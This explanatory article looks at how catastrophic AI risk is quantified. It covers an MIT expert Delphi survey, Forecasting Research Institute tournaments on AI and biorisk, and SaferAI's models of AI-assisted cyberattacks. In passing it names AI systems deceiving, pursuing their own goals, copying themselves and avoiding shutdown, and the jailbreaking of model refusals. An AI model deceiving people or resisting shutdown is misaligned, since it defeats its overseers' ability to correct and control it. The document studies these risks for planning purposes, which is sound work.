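The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that the MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps updating. Its compilers had collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorted most of them into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. Three of the 24 categories cover deliberate misuse: disinformation and surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud. Others range from discrimination and job losses to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The Repository gives planners a broad checklist, but it includes only risks that somebody has already described.

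The experts rated all 24 risks on the same five-level severity scale, which covered ten kinds of harm. Three of these harms illustrate how the levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
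| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years, so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20% probability. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were supposed to use the highest level that any one kind reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the survey.

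The experts assessed the risks twice, for two possible futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would steer the answers. As a result, the experts may have imagined very different efforts, from a few voluntary tests to strict new laws.

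### What the experts estimated

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers errors that AI spreads inadvertently.

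| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

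The intervals come from bootstrapping, which resamples the answers many times to measure how much the average changes. They show how much the result depends on which experts happened to answer, but a narrow interval doesn't mean the experts are right, because they could all share the same mistake. The half-point gap between the top two risks means little when their intervals are about 10 and 12 points wide. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so even the count of 18 is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the scale could move some of them across it.

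Mitigations lowered the estimates for all 24 risks, but none fell below 5% and five stayed above 10%. Those five were environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the three risks in the table with 11% or 12%.

The chance of catastrophe fell by just under 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, a relative drop of 44% for the first and 58% for the second. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the large drops among the highest-rated risks. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know of work already under way, or the estimates may have dropped more because they started higher. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and because nobody specified the mitigations, the drop isn't an estimate of what any particular policy would achieve.

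### How the order depends on the measure

Three risks tied for the highest mean severity at 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe ranged from 16.6% to 21.5%. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean is a weighted average of the five severity levels, and two invented risks show how risks with the same mean can have different chances of catastrophe.

| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
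|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Minor | 0% | 15% |
| 3. Substantial | 50% | 25% |
| 4. Severe | 50% | 35% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 0% | 20% |
| Mean severity | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A planner who wants to prevent the worst outcomes would put B first, even though the means are identical. The mean also treats the levels as evenly spaced. Changing a rating from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises the mean as much as changing one from "negligible" to "minor", even though the first change could represent a million deaths and the second a broken arm.

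The difference affected the published ranking. The panel gave AI misalignment, meaning systems that act against human goals or values, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and false information only 12.8%. But false information made the top five by mean severity, and misalignment did not.

The experts' greatest concerns produced a third ranking. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth at 21.6%. If all the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them, so the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

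Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks that were prominent outside their own fields, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale captures poorly. One expert who chose overreliance described a gradual loss of critical judgement that would be very hard to reverse. That is a serious worry, but it has no obvious place on a scale based on deaths, financial losses and damage to infrastructure.

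### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale puts some very different harms on the same level. It rates widespread election interference as "minor", the same as a loss of $10,000. Experts rated each risk by the highest level that any of its harms reached, so a risk could be rated catastrophic by meeting only the easiest threshold for that level.

For many risks, financial loss was probably the easiest way to meet the definition of a catastrophe. The threshold of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. On this reading, the catastrophe was already happening and its probability was close to 100%. Most of the panel can't have read the question that way, because the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was only 21.0%. Another expert pointed out that it would also count as catastrophic if a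 million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

The team had partly anticipated this problem. It first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level.

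A third expert asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. The survey's wording left this unclear, so the estimates may include harm that would have happened anyway, and a planner can't use them to work out how much AI adds to existing cybercrime. Many of the catastrophes the panel assessed would also fall outside California's SB 53, which counts only single incidents.

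The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks. Competitive dynamics, a third category, can contribute to either. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, described it to Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a model to keep up with competitors and an attacker used it to make such a weapon, the same disaster could count under all three categories.

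Nobody can combine the 24 probabilities into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the experts didn't estimate how the risks were related. For example, 18 risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance that at least one would happen if they were independent, but only a 10% chance if the same events caused all 18. The authors warn against adding the figures up.

### Panel selection and repeated rounds

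Saeri and colleagues note that people who answer a long survey about AI risk may worry about it more than those who ignore the invitation, and that experts may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. The people who rated environmental harm were also largely different from those who rated cyberattacks, so part of the gap between two risks may come from the raters. But experts also know things about the risks they study that most people don't. Selection is a reason to doubt the exact percentages, but it doesn't show how far off they are. Specialists do tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

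An average also doesn't show how widely opinions varied. The panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities could mean that most experts put the chance at about one in five, or that a third of them said 60% and the rest said about 2%. According to the paper, experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, particularly for risks with no past record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. If a minority is much more worried than the rest, a planner might want to know what that minority has seen before funding any measures.

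The three rounds may have made the answers more accurate, or only more alike. Some experts clearly learned from the comments. One raised their rating of schools' vulnerability to groups of interacting AI systems from "minimal" to "high" after considering how many such tools teachers and students now use. Another refused to change their rating on misinformation and told the others they had not thought through how much AI companies themselves depend on reliable information. A Delphi survey is designed to prompt both kinds of response, but neither shows who was right.

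The survey had no comparison group that answered only once, and the outcomes won't be known until 2030. Even then, the answers will be hard to score, because people may disagree about whether AI caused a given loss or whether truth and trust have broken down worldwide. The team also pre-filled each new round with the person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave a number unchanged.

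The later rounds cleared up only some of the misunderstandings. The published comments come from the second and third rounds, after the experts had begun to see one another's reasoning, and some experts still disagreed about what counted as harm. More rounds wouldn't fix that unless the organisers also clarified the question.

### Using the ranking in a plan

The survey ranks broad areas of risk rather than scenarios. Its "Weapons and cyberattacks" category is much broader than a threat model, because it covers a state's autonomous weapons programme, a criminal's malware and a lone attacker with a publicly available chatbot.

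The published figure of 21 percentage points for this category does not separate cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion from weapons that kill over a million people. If cyberattacks accounted for 18 of those points and weapons for only 3, a government would have reason to put software repairs and backup systems first. If the split were reversed, disease surveillance and vaccines would look more urgent. Saeri and colleagues chose broad categories because finer ones would have overburdened the experts, who already had to rate each risk in two futures.

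A planner can still use the ranking to decide where to look more closely. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity and topped the list of concerns. It also had the second-highest chance of catastrophe in the table, which stayed above 10% with mitigations. It ranks near the top whichever measure is used, so it is a sensible area for writing and testing detailed scenarios. Overreliance's rank varies with the measure, so a planner would first have to decide which measure fits the plan's purpose.

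Some risks that the experts ranked highly are missing from narrower lists. Disinformation came third among their concerns, but OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. Power centralisation scored highly on every published measure, but it isn't one of the EU Code's four specified risks. This doesn't prove that either list is wrong, because a company tracks abilities it can test, while a panel's concerns don't have to be testable.

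The experts also rated who was exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but rated users and the public as the most exposed. They agreed most at the extremes of the scale, reaching the study's standard for consensus in 81% of cases where the typical rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Some rejected the premise, including one who argued that regulators are no more responsible for AI fraud than judges are for crime, because a regulator's job is to hold others responsible.

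The survey had no questions about which measures would work or what they would cost, so its results can't show how much to spend. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech and a co-author, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The comparison supports taking the results seriously, but it is inexact. A reactor's safety limit applies to a defined accident, and many of the estimates rely on failure rates, while the panel's 10% covers anything from mass death to five years of accumulated fraud.

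The answers are also a year old. The panel finished in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the same experts might now give different numbers. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey as AI develops, which would show whether the experts' views change in response to events.

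## How forecasters estimate catastrophic risk from AI

Saeri and colleagues chose their panel for its knowledge of AI, not its forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has recruited both experts and accurate forecasters and compared their answers. Its best-known project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people who did well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years.

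### The 2022 tournament

The organisers put the participants into teams. Over four stages, team members compared their forecasts, argued about them online and revised their own. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments. On AI, doubters pointed out that people in remote places would be hard to kill, and expected humans to defend themselves. Others answered that an AI system could use many means, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

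Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people being left. The forecasts cover both misuse and AI systems acting on their own.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
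| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely by 2100 as the superforecasters did, and 35 times as likely by 2030. Yet the two groups largely agreed on priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several global threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI work was underfunded.

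### Why neither side persuaded the other

The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments, but after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when no result will soon show whether they were right. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long term.

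Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex subjects. A reader also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

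In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. But the sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion.

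So poor communication can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The disagreement was also partly about timing. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

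### What the early results showed

By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The forecasters' clearest error described in its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* concerns AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

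This doesn't show that the experts were also right about catastrophe. Across all questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and neither group beat a simple forecast that nothing would change. People who did well on the 38 questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly.

The superforecasters' own answers suggest that their error about AI progress matters. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, their median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. If such AI is arriving sooner than they expected, 0.225% was too low by their own reasoning, although 1% is still well below the experts' forecast.

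### The 2025 forecasts of biological risk

The institute's next large study used conditional questions of this kind throughout and dealt with a single threat. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Both groups then gave new estimates under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts.

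| What the experts assumed | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

For an event that kills at least 100,000 people, a rise in annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% raises expected deaths from at least 300 to at least 1,500 a year. The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it already includes the effect of whatever AI progress the experts thought likely. The difference of 1.2 percentage points therefore doesn't isolate the risk that AI adds.

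The experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza case. The safeguards included measures against jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The study also covered a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary, because anyone who can download a model can try to remove its protections. The experts had to assume that these measures were in place, so their estimates don't account for how likely governments and companies are to adopt them.

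*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a separate estimate in the same range. It considers a case in which AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. It puts the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker at 1.0% in that case, up from 0.15%. The increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians.

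### Why planners ask conditional questions

An overall forecast combines two judgements, one about whether AI will gain an ability and one about what would follow. If C is the condition and H is the harm, then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + P(not C) × P(H given not C)

Suppose two advisers both put the risk of some attack at about 0.3% a year. Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will pass a certain test, and puts the risk at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. Ben is 90% sure that AI will pass but thinks the result hardly matters, so he puts the risk at 0.31% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. A planner who saw only their overall forecasts would think they agreed. If AI passes the test, though, Anna's forecast should rise to 1.5% while Ben's should barely change.

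A planner can use the conditional question to see where Anna and Ben disagree. Running the test will settle their disagreement about AI progress, but the one about consequences needs other evidence, such as how attackers behave or how hard the laboratory work is. A planner can also decide in advance what to do if AI passes the test, much as companies do with capability thresholds. Murray and colleagues make a related argument for stating predictions in numbers rather than words. If someone predicts that damage will rise tenfold, people can see whether the prediction was wrong and learn from it, while a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

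However, a conditional forecast doesn't show that the condition causes the harm. AI that can match top virologists on a test probably has many other abilities, and the experts may have had those in mind too.

### What happened when AI met the condition

AI met the condition almost immediately. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team on the virology test. Most participants had expected this to take until after 2030. The institute thought AI had probably also met another condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

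If the experts had followed their own conditional forecasts, they would now put the risk in 2028 at about 1.5%, but there is no sign that forecasters in general did so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which the institute began planning in August 2025, after o3 had passed. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the survey used a slightly wider definition, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

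The respondents were different, so the comparison is loose. The first panel may also have taken the test as a sign of much more practical help than o3 could give, or people may be bad at predicting how they will react to news. The 1.5% is the median expert's estimate, made before the event, of what the risk would be if it happened, so planners shouldn't read it as the current risk.

Parry and colleagues surveyed the same forecasters before and after showing them the results of a trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the main tasks, but only 5% did. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after seeing the results, and their median forecast for the outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also disagreed less than in the first survey, when the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold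 spread that the median does not show.

### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

All these percentages are far lower than the Delphi panel's. The tournament's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance, and its superforecasters gave it 0.01%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, about 60 times the experts' figure and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'. The tournament covered eight years and the Delphi study only five, so the length of the forecast doesn't explain the difference.

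The tournament and the Delphi study probably differ most in their thresholds. The tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows a rough test of how much the threshold matters, because the same people answered questions with a high and a low threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

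The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, close to the Delphi results. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the same experts gave 0.08% by 2030 if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. The forecast for the lower threshold was therefore roughly 16 to 190 times as high, a range that includes the 60-fold gap. This comparison is approximate because multiplying medians isn't exact and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, although the financial threshold is the same.

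Forecasts about engineered pathogens offer a second test. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that one would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). In the survey afterwards, they gave only 0.8% for more than 10% of humanity, so the forecast was five times higher when the threshold was ten times lower. Lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to a million means dividing it by ten almost three times. If the forecast rose fivefold each time, the experts' 0.35% would become about 37% and the superforecasters' 0.01% would become about 1%. Extrapolating this far from two data points is crude, but it suggests that the threshold could explain the whole gap for the experts and only part of it for the superforecasters.

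The rest of the superforecasters' gap must come largely from who was answering, since experts' and superforecasters' answers to the same tournament question differed 35-fold. It is less clear that the Delphi panel was more worried than the tournament's experts to begin with, because many of those experts also had links to people who took AI risk seriously. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a commenter quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

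The two projects also averaged their answers differently. The tournament reports medians, while Saeri and colleagues report means, which a minority of high estimates can raise substantially. If a third of the Delphi panel said 60% and the rest said 2%, the mean would be about 21% but the median only 2%. This difference alone could produce a tenfold gap, depending on how divided the panel was.

The form of the question may also affect estimates. The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, so anyone who used whole points had to give a catastrophe either 0% or at least 1%. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on its announcement. An institute employee replied that the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody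 in the discussion cited a test on them.

The effect of incentives is harder to isolate. Tournament participants could earn money for accuracy, and the five AI experts who best predicted other people's forecasts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.03%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the experts. But everyone in the tournament had the same incentives, so this difference doesn't show how the payments affected forecasts.

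The three years between the projects probably explain little. LEAP's 2026 forecasts of 0.08% to 1% for the tournament's threshold lie on either side of the 0.35% that experts gave in 2022. This is some evidence that experts did not simply become far more alarmed, even though LEAP's panel has raised its expectations of AI in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters predicted a larger effect of AI on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

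### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters usually learn how accurate they are by comparing many predictions with what happened, but this works poorly for rare events. If one person puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, the chance of ten years without one is 97% under the first forecast and 86% under the second. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower forecast by only 1.13 to 1, and it would take about 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies this slow feedback, and the lack of good short-term substitutes, as reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject.

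For questions beyond 2030, the tournament's organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. This method gives a result within weeks, and Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether that holds over decades. The superforecasters outscored the experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

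LEAP has a similar difficulty when it settles a question by opinion. One such question is whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This avoids an argument about definitions, but forecasters then have to predict their colleagues' views as well as the technology. The institute revised its first LEAP report after a reader found an error involving the framing of another question of this type.

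The other approach is to find short-term questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about the long term. The sceptics and the concerned group spent much of their eight weeks looking for such questions. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Such a small change is disappointing but not surprising, since people who expected one result to settle the matter would probably disagree less already.

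Forecasting questions about AI's abilities resolve fastest. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. But such a result gives little evidence of how many people would misuse the ability or whether they would succeed.

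Planners learn more from questions about events closer to the harm. Parry and colleagues asked their panel how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast rose to 0.7%, so a study lasting weeks could more than double an estimate that would otherwise take centuries to check.

For cybercrime, planners can use the losses the FBI already reports, which were nearly $21 billion for 2025. LEAP's experts predicted losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. For 2031, they predicted $46 billion and $70 billion respectively. Each year's total will show which path losses are following, but most of the losses come from ordinary fraud, and a steady rise in fraud is weak evidence about a single catastrophic attack.

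## Nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The FBI's totals combine many kinds of crime, so they can't show which attacks AI makes worse, or how. In December 2025 SaferAI, the group that scored companies' safety frameworks, published two papers on estimating AI's effect on one kind of attack at a time. In the first, Murray and colleagues set out a general method for building quantitative risk models. The second, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies that method to nine cyberattack scenarios.

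Both papers start from the objection that capability thresholds show what an AI system can do, but not how much harm would follow or how much a safeguard would reduce it. SaferAI wants developers to be able to say, for example, that if a system scores above some level on a test, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that figure with a fixed limit, much as the US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

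### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

The team described each attack by its attacker, target and type. It graded attackers on the research organisation RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It took targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, and used a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks as the starting point for its list of attack types. Murray and colleagues give 560 as an illustrative number of combinations, which matches five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the US infrastructure list and seven types of attack (5 × 16 × 7).

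Modelling a single scenario can take specialists up to a month of part-time work, so the team could not model all of these in detail. It used four rules to narrow the list. It favoured attacks that were already common (historical prevalence), removed unrealistic combinations such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure (realism), kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference (expected uplift), and dropped near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped refine the list over several rounds, leaving nine scenarios.

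| Attacker | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur with up to $1,000 | Smaller businesses | Divert payments |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Smaller organisations with sensitive data | Extort money over stolen data |
| One to three criminals with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Sell access to other criminals |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Disrupt a service, sometimes for ransom |
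| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Small and medium-sized companies | Collect a ransom |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Large companies | Collect a ransom |
| Leading cyber institution | Regional electricity company | Cause a local power cut |
| Leading cyber institution | Large electricity company | Cut power to about 1 million customers |
| Top unit of a leading state | Maker of missiles and aircraft | Steal designs |

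The two ransom scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, as do the two power-cut scenarios. The team paired them to see whether AI helps attackers take on larger, better-defended victims.

The team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so finding that AI helps in most of them is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general. Most of the nine are serious crimes rather than catastrophes. The team describes losses in the billions for only one, the attack on the large electricity company. Those losses would pass the financial threshold in California's SB 53 but fall far short of the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For simplicity, the team counts harm only in dollars, although it acknowledges that attacks on infrastructure can kill people.

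### Multiplying four factors

The team calculates the risk of each scenario from four factors:

Expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

It first estimates the baseline from crime statistics, company reports and past cases, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. One expert reviews each baseline.

The ransom attack on a smaller company shows how the calculation works. The baseline has about 200 criminal groups, which seek an average ransom of about $100,000. An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the team estimates the chance of each step on the assumption that the one before has worked, and then multiplies. The six least certain steps have baseline success rates of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%, which gives an overall chance of about 3.3%. (Any further steps have rates of at least 85%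 and would lower this somewhat.) Suppose each group makes 50 attempts a year, an invented figure to complete the example. Then expected ransom payments are

200 × 50 × 3.3% × $100,000 ≈ $33 million a year

The full risk model also includes victims' recovery costs.

Because the factors are multiplied together, AI can add a lot of risk even if no single factor changes dramatically. If AI raised the number of groups by a fifth, attempts by half, the chance of success by half and the average ransom by a tenth, expected payments would almost triple, to about $97 million.

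Errors multiply in the same way, and the baseline is already uncertain because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. Payment amounts also change quickly. Murray and colleagues cite figures for LockBit, a criminal ransomware service that police disrupted in February 2024. Its customers collected about $30,000 per payment in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025. Using either figure instead of $100,000 would cut the estimate by at least 70% before accounting for AI's effect.

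### From benchmark scores to risk estimates

To add AI to the calculation, the team needed to measure what an AI system can do. It looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team wanted tests that no AI system had yet mastered, so that the risk models could also cover stronger systems.

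No data directly connect a score on either test to, say, the number of criminal groups in the world. The team asked specialists to make that connection, using a variant of the Delphi method called the IDEA protocol. The letters stand for its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and makes a first estimate alone.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and reasons.
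3. Estimate: each expert gives a second, final estimate.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the final estimates.

The questions were conditional, like those in the forecasting studies of biological risk. Experts estimated what the value of a given factor would be if a particular task were the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve and attackers had full access to that system. They gave their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range.

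The smaller-company scenario had ten uncertain factors, and the team asked about five tasks of increasing difficulty for each. Every expert therefore had to provide 50 sets of estimates and reasons per round. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part assessed only this scenario. Superforecasters led their discussion.

For the other eight, the team simulated experts by prompting an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists, including a network defender and an intelligence analyst. A human expert then checked all the resulting uplift estimates for implausible values.

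The experts gave ranges as answers, and the team combined them using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from curves fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The results show how widely the estimates of total damage vary.

Drawing all the values in a run from one expert keeps that person's estimates together. Suppose Anna thinks AI will double both the number of attempts and the chance of success, and Ben thinks it will change neither. Damage is then four times the baseline on Anna's view and unchanged on Ben's, so the average is 2.5 times the baseline. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each factor, half the runs would combine Anna's answer on one with Ben's on the other. Those runs would show damage doubling, which neither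 expert expects, and the average would fall to 2.25.

The shape of each range matters too. For factors with no natural upper limit, such as damage or the number of attempts, the team uses a curve whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If a group most likely makes 50 attempts a year, but could make as few as 20 or as many as 200, the mean is 70. If the range is only 30 to 70, the mean is 50. Someone who narrows the range can therefore lower the expected damage without changing the most likely value.

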